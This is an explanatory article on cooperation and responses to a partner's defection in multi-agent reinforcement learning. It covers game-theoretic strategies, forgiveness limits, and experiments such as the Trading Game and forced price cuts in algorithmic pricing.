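# Cooperation after a partner defects in multi-agent reinforcement learning

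## Social dilemmas and the agents that learn to play them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment, each from its own rewards. Researchers use it to study cooperation, usually by placing the agents in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting (benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing) but all do better if all cooperate. Agents sometimes still learn to cooperate. It is less clear what they do after a partner (another agent in the same game, whose actions affect their reward) stops cooperating, and whether cooperation returns. That depends on the game, on how the agents learn, and on whether the partner defected once by mistake, switched to defecting permanently, or left the game.

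### The donation game

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police separate two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. The donation game is its simplest numerical form. Two players choose at the same moment. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, write the four payoffs as b − c when both cooperate, 0 when both defect, and −c for a lone cooperator whose defecting partner collects b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent's own payoff is:

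| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns an agent 3 instead of 2 if its partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if its partner defects. Either way, the agent keeps the 1 it would give up by cooperating, and its choice cannot influence the partner because both choose at the same time. The same reasoning holds for the partner, so two self-interested players end with 0 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

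Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability w, and that the partner cooperates until the agent first defects and never again after that. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 per round for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. An agent that defects from the start gets 3 once and 0 from then on. Cooperating earns more when 2/(1 − w) is more than 3, or equivalently when w is more than 1/3. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the comparison for any payoffs, which reduces to w > c/b for the donation game.

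The result depends entirely on the partner responding to the other player's moves. Defecting is the best reply both to a partner that always cooperates, against which it earns 3 every round, and to one that always defects. Milder conditional strategies than the one above can also make cooperation worthwhile, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. However, if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

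Even with an open horizon, always defecting is still an equilibrium, but it is one of many. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that once a game is long enough, equilibria can support nearly any payoff that leaves each player no worse off than it could guarantee itself alone. Game theory alone therefore cannot determine whether a pair of agents will cooperate, because the equilibrium they reach depends on how they learn.

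### How the agents learn

An agent acts by a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent has observed into a choice of action. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward tends to rise. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In a repeated game, γ plays the same role as the probability w of another round. Training is divided into episodes, and the environment resets after each one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used episodes of 1,000 steps and a γ of 0.99, which gives a reward 100 steps away a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one.

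That work uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the discounted reward that follows each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the best estimate for the next situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to increase expected reward, without such a rule for choosing actions.

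Neither independent learning nor self-play requires any notion of a partner. In independent learning, each agent runs its own algorithm on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself.

Independent learners in a social dilemma often end in mutual defection, and Wolfe and Plotkin show why algebraically. A policy can be described by two probabilities: p, of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, of cooperating after the partner defected. The policy's forgiveness is q, and the gap r = p − q measures how strongly it reciprocates. If an agent raises its long-run rate of cooperation by x, it loses cx. The partner's rate rises by rx, where r is the partner's gap, and the agent gains brx. More cooperation therefore raises the agent's reward only if br > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the partner's gap must exceed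 1/3.

Policies that start at random are, on average, about as likely to cooperate after a partner defects as after it cooperates, so learning usually pushes them towards defection. Once both agents always defect, neither responds to the other's actions, and a small step back towards cooperation doesn't increase either agent's reward. Each update is correct for the partner's current policy but doesn't account for the partner's own learning.

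In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on a game that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with every payoff lowered by 2. Over 50 training runs, the learners finished with an average of −1.98 per step. Sampling noise cannot explain this result, since one version of the learners computed its gradients exactly and scored the same. Heavy discounting of future rewards cannot explain it either, since γ was 0.96. Cooperative equilibria existed, but the learners did not reach them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls such equilibria "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximise only their own reward.

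*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception, in which Q-learners remember one round and play against copies of themselves. If their initial estimates are optimistic enough, repeated mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting until it falls below the still untested estimate for cooperating. Both copies then switch together, find that mutual cooperation brings higher rewards, and settle on a policy that cooperates whenever the two made the same move in the previous round. The proof also covers agents that occasionally choose a random move. Self-play is probably a large part of why they come to cooperate, because a copy switches exactly when the agent does, while an independent partner might not.

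Wolfe and Plotkin found another route to cooperation, which requires neither copies nor foresight. They simulated 2,500 gradient learners, each playing all the others. When all had the same learning rate, which sets how far an agent moves at each update, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely, it ended in a policy that reciprocates cooperation and forgives some defections. The slow learners had kept their tendency to reciprocate for long enough that cooperating with the population became rewarding again. Independent learners therefore have a strong tendency to defect under known conditions, but they do not always do so.

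### Sequential social dilemmas

In the donation game, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that in real dilemmas people cooperate over time, to varying degrees, and while seeing only part of what others are doing. An agent in such a dilemma must learn how to cooperate or defect while also learning which to do.

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma by extending the payoffs of matrix-game social dilemmas to games that unfold over many states. The definition uses two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, and the long-run payoffs when policies from these sets meet: R to each of two cooperators, P to each of two defectors, S to a cooperator that meets a defector, and T to that defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (greed is a reason to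 defect) or P > S (fear is a reason to defect) holds. The donation game with R = 2, P = 0, S = −1 and T = 3 satisfies all of these conditions. The experimenter decides which policies count as cooperative or defecting. Leibo and colleagues set thresholds on a measured behaviour, and policies that fall between the thresholds belong to neither set.

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" introduced two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a set time after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself. Frequent firing counts as defection, and agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce during training than when they were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and every wolf near the capture receives a reward that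 grows with the number of wolves present. Hunting alone counts as defection, and it became rarer as the bonus for joint captures grew.

Gathering and Wolfpack both contain prisoner's dilemmas. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming the beam, and less in Wolfpack, where it is coordinating the hunt. More patient agents, those with a higher γ, defected more in both games, although patience supports cooperation in the repeated donation game. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the agent can harvest undisturbed, so a patient agent values it more. The exact defection rates mean little now, since the experiments used small networks in 2017, but patience can encourage defection in any game where defecting means giving up reward now for more later.

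Later work relies mostly on three other environments:

- In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing when pollution in a river rises too high. An agent cannot clean and harvest at once, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) explains, so each gains by leaving the cleaning to others.
- In Harvest, apples regrow faster where more apples remain nearby, and never in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the result as a tragedy of the commons: fast picking pays each agent at once and can leave the whole group with less.
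- In Coins, a red and a blue agent each earn 1 for any coin, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Cooperating means collecting only one's own colour, as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) puts it, and two agents that take every coin average zero.

The damage from a partner's defection depends on the type of social dilemma. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) contrasts Cleanup, where agents who clean give up reward to benefit everyone, with dilemmas of restraint, where every agent faces the same temptation. In Cleanup, a few agents can do the cleaning for the whole group, which makes the group vulnerable to their defection, and its score does not reflect this. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests language models in a game of this type, measures the effective number of cleaners. This number is 5 if five agents share the cleaning equally and 1 if a single agent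 does it all. A group with a value near 1 risks losing its apples if its main cleaner stops.

In Harvest, a healthy stock of apples is poor evidence of restraint. *Gossip Agents* reports that, in earlier studies, learning agents kept the apples growing by using a beam to put rivals out of play for a while. Judging whether agents cooperate therefore requires looking at their actions as well as their rewards.

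### Responding and relearning

After a partner defects, an agent's behaviour can change within an episode or between episodes. In their policy-gradient experiments, Foerster and colleagues updated policies only between episodes. Within an episode, the policy's parameters are frozen, so the agent can respond to its partner only through its observations and memory, and earlier training determines how it responds to a defection.

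An agent's memory limits how it can respond to a defection. In the repeated donation game, a policy that remembers one round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Bertrand and colleagues note that an agent with no memory of past rounds cannot condition on its partner's past actions and so cannot retaliate. The same limit applies in grid games, where a network that receives only the current view can react to a rival in front of it but has no record of what that rival did 200 steps ago. For Coins, Foerster and colleagues used recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step.

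Learning works on the slower scale, and it can take the agent somewhere else. Consider an agent with p = 1 and q = 0.3 whose partner turns to constant defection. With its policy frozen, the agent cooperates in 30 per cent of rounds, loses 0.3 a round on average, and goes on like that for as long as the partner defects. If the partner cooperates again, the agent does so in the next round. Now let the agent keep learning. Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient for this case is zero for p, which a constant defector never puts to use, and −c for q. Each update lowers forgiveness and leaves the rest of the policy alone. Once q reaches zero the agent still answers cooperation with cooperation but never offers any after a defection, and two such agents that fall into mutual defection stay there. (In a neural network the same parameters serve many situations, so p may suffer as well.)

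A report that cooperation "collapsed" or "recovered" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the agents were still learning. A frozen agent's recovery is a property of its policy, while a learning agent's recovery also depends on how long the defection lasted and what the agent learned from it.

### Lapse, lasting defection and withdrawal

A partner's single or accidental defection also needs to be distinguished from sustained, deliberate defection. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a single defection leaves a cooperating agent with −1 instead of 2 and gives the partner 1 more than cooperating would. That loss is modest compared with the 2 a round that each would forgo by never cooperating again. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes an example of apparent defection by accident, a version of Cleanup in which an agent's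 cleaning beam fails half the time, so an agent doing its share can look like a free-rider.

Lasting defection calls for a different response, because an agent that keeps cooperating loses 1 every round. The best it can do is 0, unless it changes the partner's behaviour. But the first round of lasting defection looks exactly like a lapse, so the agent has to respond before it can use later rounds to tell the two apart.

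Withdrawal means that the partner stops taking part, whether by choice, through failure or because another agent removed it. In a two-player donation game, this leaves the remaining player with no one to respond to. In a larger group, the effect depends on what the partner had been doing. The others have more work to do if a cleaner leaves Cleanup, but more apples to collect when they lose a rival in Harvest. The remaining agents may not be able to detect a withdrawal. In the same version of Cleanup, each agent sees a 15-by-15 window of a 20-by-25 map, so it cannot tell whether a partner outside that window is cleaning, idling or gone.

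## How an agent can respond when its partner defects

Game theorists studied responses to defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma long before anyone trained neural networks to play it. The strategies they studied are simple enough to work through by hand, so they are useful reference points for trained agents, whose policies are harder to interpret.

### Six responses

A partner's defection leaves an agent with six broad options:

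- It can cooperate unconditionally, as if nothing had happened.
- It can retaliate, defecting in response and cooperating again once the partner does.
- It can stop for good, defecting in every later round whatever the partner does.
- It can forgive, cooperating after the defection without waiting for the partner to cooperate first.
- It can try to re-engage the partner, acting so as to bring it back into the joint activity.
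- It can leave, so that the two no longer interact.

Several of these responses look the same at first. An agent that retaliates and one that stops cooperating for good make the same moves as long as the partner keeps defecting, so an observer can tell them apart only if the partner cooperates again. An agent that forgives two defections in three will usually look like an unconditional cooperator if the observer sees only one defection. To identify a response, an experimenter therefore has to control the partner's moves for several rounds.

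The word "forgiveness" also has two uses. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) defined it informally as a rule's propensity to cooperate in the moves after the other player has defected. The probability q is narrower because it covers only the round immediately after a defection. A player that answers every defection with a single defection and then cooperates again is forgiving by Axelrod's definition but has q = 0.

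### The classical strategies

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament in which every program played every other for 200 moves. On each move, a player earned 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned. It also won a second tournament with 62 entries.

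Grim trigger cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects in every later round. In Axelrod's tournament, an entry called FRIEDMAN played this way and scored lowest of the eight entries that were never the first to defect. Tit-for-two-tats, which is more forgiving than tit-for-tat because it defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, would have won. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample program, but nobody submitted it.

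These rankings depend heavily on which strategies enter. In 2004 and 2005, researchers held new tournaments to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book. In the one closest to his design, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of 50, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Steven Kuhn, revised 2025).

Two other strategies cope better with mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the partner defects. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that a player can be somewhat generous in this way without being exposed to exploitation. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after either of the two higher payoffs and switches after either of the two lower ones. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and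 Sigmund, 1993) reported that it was unexpectedly successful in simulations of evolving populations.

| Strategy | After the partner's first defection | While the partner keeps defecting | After the partner cooperates again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperates with probability q | Cooperates with probability q | Cooperates |
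| Tit-for-tat | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Grim trigger | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Defects | Cooperates every second round | Repeats its own last move |

Win-stay lose-shift fits none of the six responses neatly. If a partner defects once and cooperates in the next round, the win-stay lose-shift player defects in that next round, earns its highest payoff, and so keeps defecting for as long as the partner cooperates.

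None of the five strategies is designed to restore a partner's cooperation, though two later ones come closer. Gradual tit-for-tat punishes for longer each time the partner defects, but follows every punishment with two rounds of cooperation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an apology. This lets it settle quickly into cooperation with a partner that plays tit-for-tat but opens with a defection. Omega tit-for-tat keeps a measure of whether the players are stuck taking turns to defect, and cooperates to break the cycle once the measure passes a threshold.

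Both are fixed rules, and the term "re-engagement" fits them only loosely. In the donation game, a player can signal only by cooperating or defecting, so an attempt to re-engage a partner may be the same move as forgiveness. Re-engagement and forgiveness are easier to tell apart when an agent has other ways to draw its partner back, as in experiments with children and apes.

Leaving has no equivalent in the standard game, because Axelrod assumes that a player can neither eliminate the other nor run away. If leaving ended the donation game, the agent would get 0 a round, the same as under mutual defection, and cooperation could not resume. An agent can gain by leaving if it can find a better partner, which requires a game with more than two players, or if it can get reward from outside the game.

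### After a single lapse

Suppose two players, A and B, have the same strategy and are cooperating in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each earning 2 a round. B then defects once by mistake, and neither player makes another mistake. In that round, A earns −1 and B earns 3.

If both agents play tit-for-tat and B defects once, A copies the defection in the next round while B copies A's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting. Each alternately earns 3 and −1, an average of 1 a round instead of the 2 they would earn by both cooperating.

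A single defection can set off a run of alternating retaliation, which Axelrod called an echo. In one of his tournament games, tit-for-tat played JOSS, a version of tit-for-tat that also defected 10 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated. JOSS's first unprovoked defection, on move 6, started an echo. Another on move 25 started a second echo, with defections on the moves when each player had still been cooperating, so both then defected until the end. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, when each could have scored 600. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) points out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single game. It does well only by letting both players do well, which an echo prevents.

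A second mistake can also end an echo, because if the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both players go back to cooperating. With a small chance of error on every move, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average reward is (2 + 0 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1, the same as for two players that choose at random. Rarer errors do not improve this long-run average, because they lengthen spells of mutual cooperation, echoes and mutual defection alike. This is why Molander found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels".

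Two grim players do even worse. A defects in the next round, while B, which has not yet seen A defect, cooperates. After that, both defect and earn 0 for the rest of the game.

Two win-stay lose-shift players recover quickly. A earned −1 and switches to defecting, while B earned 3 and repeats its defection. Both then earn 0 and switch to cooperating, so mutual defection lasts only one round. If B plays tit-for-tat instead, the pair cycles through a defection by A alone, a mutual defection and a defection by B alone. Mutual cooperation never returns, and each player averages 2/3 a round. An agent that recovers well with a copy of itself may therefore not recover with a different partner.

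If both players are generous with q = 2/3, A retaliates against the lapse with probability 1/3. If A does retaliate, B retaliates in turn with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliatory defections is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. For any q above zero, the sum is (1 − q)/q, so players with q = 1/3 can expect 2 retaliatory defections, and players with q = 0.1 can expect 9.

| Strategy of both players | What follows the lapse | Joint reward lost, counting the lapse |
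|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperation at once | 2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 2/3 | Half a retaliatory defection, on average | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating defections | 2 a round, without end |
| Grim trigger | One retaliation, then mutual defection | 2 a round for two rounds, then 4 a round without end |

### Against a permanent defector

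Now suppose that B's defection is the first of many and that B will never cooperate again. An unconditional cooperator loses 1 in every round, and B gains 3. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Win-stay lose-shift defects after the first round, earns 0, switches back to cooperating and loses 1 again, so it cooperates in every second round for as long as B defects. Over 100 rounds the totals are:

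| Agent's strategy | Agent's total reward | Defector's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −100 | 300 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 2/3 (expected) | −67 | 201 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | −50 | 150 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | −1 | 3 |

Apart from the tie between tit-for-tat and grim trigger, this ranking reverses the one for a single lapse. The strategies that restore cooperation with the least lost reward after a mistake lose the most to a partner that never cooperates.

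The defector's rewards also determine how forgiving an agent can afford to be. A partner that always cooperates with a generous player earns b − c a round. A partner that always defects collects b each time the player forgives it, for an average of qb. Cooperating pays the partner at least as well as defecting if

qb ≤ b − c, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on q is 2/3. Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for cooperation to be worthwhile, that the other player's gap r = p − q must exceed c/b, gives the same limit when p = 1, except that it excludes q = 2/3 itself. At that value the partner is indifferent, because it gains 1 from a lapse and loses 1, on average, in the retaliation that follows. A designer who wants defection to leave the partner worse off has to set q below 2/3.

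Molander's formula covers other prisoner's dilemmas as well. In the notation R, P, S and T for the four payoffs, the limit is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). Both reduce to 1 − c/b in the donation game. With Axelrod's payoffs the smaller is 1/3. (The encyclopedia entry gives 25 per cent for those payoffs, which does not follow from the formula it prints.)

The limit on q is lower in short games. If another round follows with probability w, a defector collects b in the first round and an average of qb in each later one, and the limit becomes 1 − c/(wb). For b = 3 and c = 1, the limit falls from 2/3 to 1/3 when w is 0.5. It reaches zero at w = 1/3, where even tit-for-tat barely deters defection.

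Against win-stay lose-shift, a permanent defector earns b/2 on average. It could earn b − c by cooperating, which is more than b/2 only if b > 2c. With c = 1, the strategy therefore deters permanent defection when b = 3 but not when b = 1.5.

All these limits assume a partner that will change its behaviour if cooperating brings it more reward. A partner that has broken down or runs a fixed policy will keep defecting whatever q is, and the forgiving agent will keep losing qc a round. Frequent errors also weaken the case for forgiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that as the chance of error approaches one half, the partner's moves become close to random and defecting is the best reply. Leniency can still do better when errors are less frequent. In a tournament that altered 10 per cent of moves, tit-for-tat came sixth of 21, behind tit-for-two-tats.

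### Is unconditional cooperation a dominated strategy?

Some researchers conclude from losses like these that agents should never learn to cooperate unconditionally. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) train agents to influence how a partner learns. They write that unconditional cooperation "is usually a dominated strategy", so they do not compare their agents with agents whose modified training objectives could make them cooperate unconditionally.

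A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well against every possible partner and better against at least one. Zhao and colleagues offer two examples. The first is cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which is dominated because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. The second is unconditional cooperation against defecting opponents in the repeated game. This is a poor reply to those opponents, but the example doesn't establish dominance because it considers only one kind of partner.

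A partner might defect once by mistake, then cooperate unless the agent retaliates, in which case it defects for good. Over ten rounds, an unconditional cooperator earns −1 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 17. A tit-for-tat player earns −1 in the first round and 3 when it retaliates in the second. In the third round it copies the partner's last move and cooperates, but the partner defects, so it earns −1 again. Both defect from then on, which earns it 0 per round and leaves its total at 1. Against a permanent defector, the unconditional cooperator would earn −10 and the tit-for-tat player −1.

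Retaliating can earn an agent less even against a more forgiving partner. If a tit-for-tat player defects once by mistake, an agent that keeps cooperating earns 2 a round afterwards, while an agent that also plays tit-for-tat averages 1 a round.

No strategy dominates unconditional cooperation in the repeated donation game if w is more than c/b. Any other strategy must defect at some point. Suppose the partner makes the moves that lead to that point, then cooperates until the agent next defects, and defects from then on. The other strategy earns at most b in total from that point, while unconditional cooperation earns b − c every round. As the earlier comparison for this kind of partner showed, unconditional cooperation earns more whenever w exceeds c/b. This extends Axelrod's proof that no strategy is best against all partners when the future matters enough.

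"Usually" might instead refer to the partners that researchers usually consider. If the only possible partners are unconditional cooperators, permanent defectors and error-free tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat dominates unconditional cooperation because it does better against the defectors and equally well against the other two. The claim then depends on leaving out the cases in which retaliation does the most damage, which are mistakes and partners that abandon an agent for retaliating.

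Zhao and colleagues' claim that reciprocity encourages other self-interested learners to cooperate, and that unconditional cooperation does not, is better supported. An unconditional cooperator has r = 0, so a learning partner always gains by defecting more often. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the same weakness in evolving populations. Unconditional cooperators do just as well as tit-for-tat players while everyone cooperates, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once there are enough of them, permanent defectors can invade by exploiting them. With b = 3 and c = 1 and a long game, a rare defector averages 3 a round from unconditional cooperators and almost nothing from tit-for-tat players, while everyone else averages 2. The defector therefore does better than the others once unconditional cooperators make up more than two-thirds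 of the population. That share equals the forgiveness limit because a defector's payoff depends only on how often it meets cooperation, whether from one generous player or from many different players.

Teaching agents to cooperate unconditionally is thus risky when their partners learn, but sensible with some fixed partners. A partner that defects may be a permanent defector, with probability π, or may have lapsed once and will abandon an agent that retaliates. An unconditional cooperator then expects 2(1 − π) − π per round from that point on, while tit-for-tat averages close to 0 over a long game. Unconditional cooperation earns more if fewer than two-thirds of such partners are permanent defectors.

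### How long to persist, and at what cost

An agent could keep cooperating for a set number of rounds after its partner defects, and then defect too. It loses 10 over ten such rounds, and five rounds of restored mutual cooperation, at 2 each, would make up the loss. However, a partner can learn to defect as often as a fixed allowance permits. Against tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, a partner that defects every second round averages 2.5, more than the 2 it would earn by cooperating, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages only 0.5.

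Any description of an agent as "persistent" after a defection must therefore include what kind of failure it faced, how long it had to recover cooperation and how much it lost in the meantime. Two generous players with q = 0.1 restore cooperation within three rounds of a lapse only 27 per cent of the time, but within ten rounds 65 per cent of the time, so a short test would usually record a collapse where a longer one would record a recovery. Against a permanent defector, the same player loses 0.1 a round, a tenth of what an unconditional cooperator loses, and neither gets the partner to cooperate again.

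## What trained agents do when a partner is made to defect or withdraw

Trained policies rarely contain rules that a person could trace by hand, so the most direct way to find out how an agent responds to defection is to make its partner defect.

In a forced-defection test, an experimenter trains agents together until their behaviour settles, then usually freezes their policies. The agents play normally until the experimenter overrides one agent's actions to make it defect for one or more steps. That agent's own policy then takes over again, and the experimenter records what the others do. A withdrawal test works the same way, except that the experimenter keeps the agent out of the game.

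Agents that have settled into cooperation rarely defect on their own, and when one does, whatever prompted it may also have changed its partner's behaviour. When an experimenter forces the defection, nothing in the game caused it, so comparing the run with an undisturbed one shows what the defection changed. The comparison doesn't show why the partner responded as it did, and researchers disagree about this in the best-known case, which involves pricing programs.

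### The Trading Game

Garbus and Pollack (2023) ran an unusually varied set of these tests in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their Trading Game puts four agents on a grid with patches of fruit on one side and patches of greens on the other. At every step, an agent eats 0.1 units of each food it carries. It earns a reward of 1 if it eats both foods in that step and 0.1 if it eats only one. Days and nights last 24 steps each. In the dark, an agent can lose up to 10 reward per step unless it is in a small area around a campfire. Gathering both foods from the patches means staying out after dark, so most agents gather one kind and then spend the night next to agents carrying the other.

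The game has no trading mechanism. An agent can put down half a unit of food or pick up whatever lies on its cell, and nothing obliges another agent to give anything back. For about 45,000 training iterations the agents sat out the nights, and then they began to trade. In four of the five training runs they formed two pairs, and every pair settled on a routine Garbus and Pollack call drop-and-swap. The partners stand on neighbouring cells, each put down half a unit, then swap places and pick up what the other left. Over three nights a pair traded about 4.5 units of each food, close to the practical maximum.

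Reciprocal trade seems to have required long, idle nights beside the same partner. When Garbus and Pollack reduced or removed the penalty for darkness, agents traded less and seldom gave anything in return for what they received.

### Cheating by a partner and theft by an outsider

An agent can cheat at drop-and-swap in two ways. It can put down food, wait for its partner to do the same, and pick its own food up again before collecting the partner's. Or it can put down nothing and try to grab what its partner has dropped. Garbus and Pollack made every agent in the four paired runs try both. Each time, the partner took its food back, returning to its original cell if necessary, and the experimenters never got any food without giving some in return.

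These agents forgave no defections, which is stricter than the rewards seem to require. Garbus and Pollack estimate that a completed exchange adds about 4.5 to an agent's total reward, while losing half a unit for nothing lowers it by only 0.5. In a donation game where the recipient gains roughly ten times what the donor gives up, an agent could forgive about 90 per cent of defections and its partner would still gain by cooperating.

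The timing probably explains much of the difference. In the donation game, an agent discovers a defection only after it has already cooperated. In drop-and-swap, it can see its partner stay put or reach for the food while it can still take back its own offer. It loses almost nothing by taking the offer back, so it has little reason to forgive. The agents were also preventing a loss rather than retaliating after one. Garbus and Pollack do not report how soon the partners traded again, so their test shows that the agents guarded against cheating but not that cooperation recovered.

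The agents responded much less consistently to outsiders. When the experimenters made each agent interfere with the pair it didn't belong to, these outsiders stole at least one piece of food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the outsider. Others would not begin an exchange while it stood next to them, and a pair might guard against one outsider but not another. In some cases the outsider stole during the pair's first exchange, and the partners then refused to trade any more.

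That last response, to stop trading, is the clearest collapse of cooperation in these experiments, and neither partner had caused it. If the thief took one of the two pieces in every exchange, then by Garbus and Pollack's estimates the partner that still received food would gain about 4.5 and the robbed partner would lose 0.5. The pair would therefore do better overall if they kept trading, but the robbed agent would do worse unless the two took turns being robbed. Garbus and Pollack do not report how many pairs stopped trading or whether any started again on a later night.

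Garbus and Pollack suggest that how well a pair defends itself against theft depends on when it learned to trade relative to the other pair. If one pair learns to trade long before the other, the other two agents have a strong incentive to become good at stealing, and the first pair has to learn to stop them. If both pairs learn to trade at about the same time, stealing soon earns less reward than trading, and neither pair practises defence much. They could not test this because they had no good measure of how strongly a pair defended itself. If this is correct, an agent's response to a defection depends on which defections it encountered in training.

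### When the usual partner is missing

To test whether agents would trade with anyone besides their usual partners, Garbus and Pollack kept those partners away from the campfire and left agents from opposite pairs together. Many of these new pairs traded nothing. Some exchanged half a unit and stopped, and some came close to the 4.5 units that established partners traded.

Many of the agents stopped trading altogether after losing one partner, even though they had spent every night of training within a few cells of each other, carried complementary foods, and already knew a way to exchange them. Each agent's observations show separately where each of the other three is, so a policy can easily come to depend on one particular partner. An agent may then have learned to trade with that partner but not with others.

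### A gift that kept a third agent away

In the fifth training run, the agents spread out unevenly over the patches. One gathered both foods by itself and had little need to trade. Two others, which Garbus and Pollack label orange and blue, shared a patch of fruit, while another, pink, had a patch of greens to itself. Pink and blue could trade, but orange was in the way. In every evaluation, pink first put down some greens, orange went to collect them, and pink and blue traded while orange was gone.

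Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, the anthropologists' term for letting others take food when it isn't worth defending. To test whether the gift mattered, they took control of pink and withheld the gift. Orange then stood where pink and blue needed to trade, and when blue put down a piece of fruit for pink, orange moved onto it first. The experimenter playing pink took back the greens, and the exchange failed.

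When pink stopped contributing, it lost its trade with blue. Garbus and Pollack call orange's interference an indirect form of punishment, and it may have worked as one during training by making pink better off if it left the gift. But interfering immediately got orange a piece of fruit, whether or not pink ever resumed its gifts, so it is weak evidence that orange was acting to get pink to resume them. The test also doesn't show how pink's own policy would have responded, since a person had to move pink throughout because it never tried to trade before leaving its gift. The same arrangement appeared in three of ten further runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

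### Forced price cuts

Economists have run the same kind of test on programs that set prices. Two sellers that both charge high prices are cooperating at their customers' expense, and either could earn more for a while by undercutting the other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners in a simulation of such a market. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices, remembering only the two prices from the period before. The competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single period, was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.92. Over 1,000 training runs, the programs learned prices that earned, on average, 85 per cent of the extra profit available from full cooperation.

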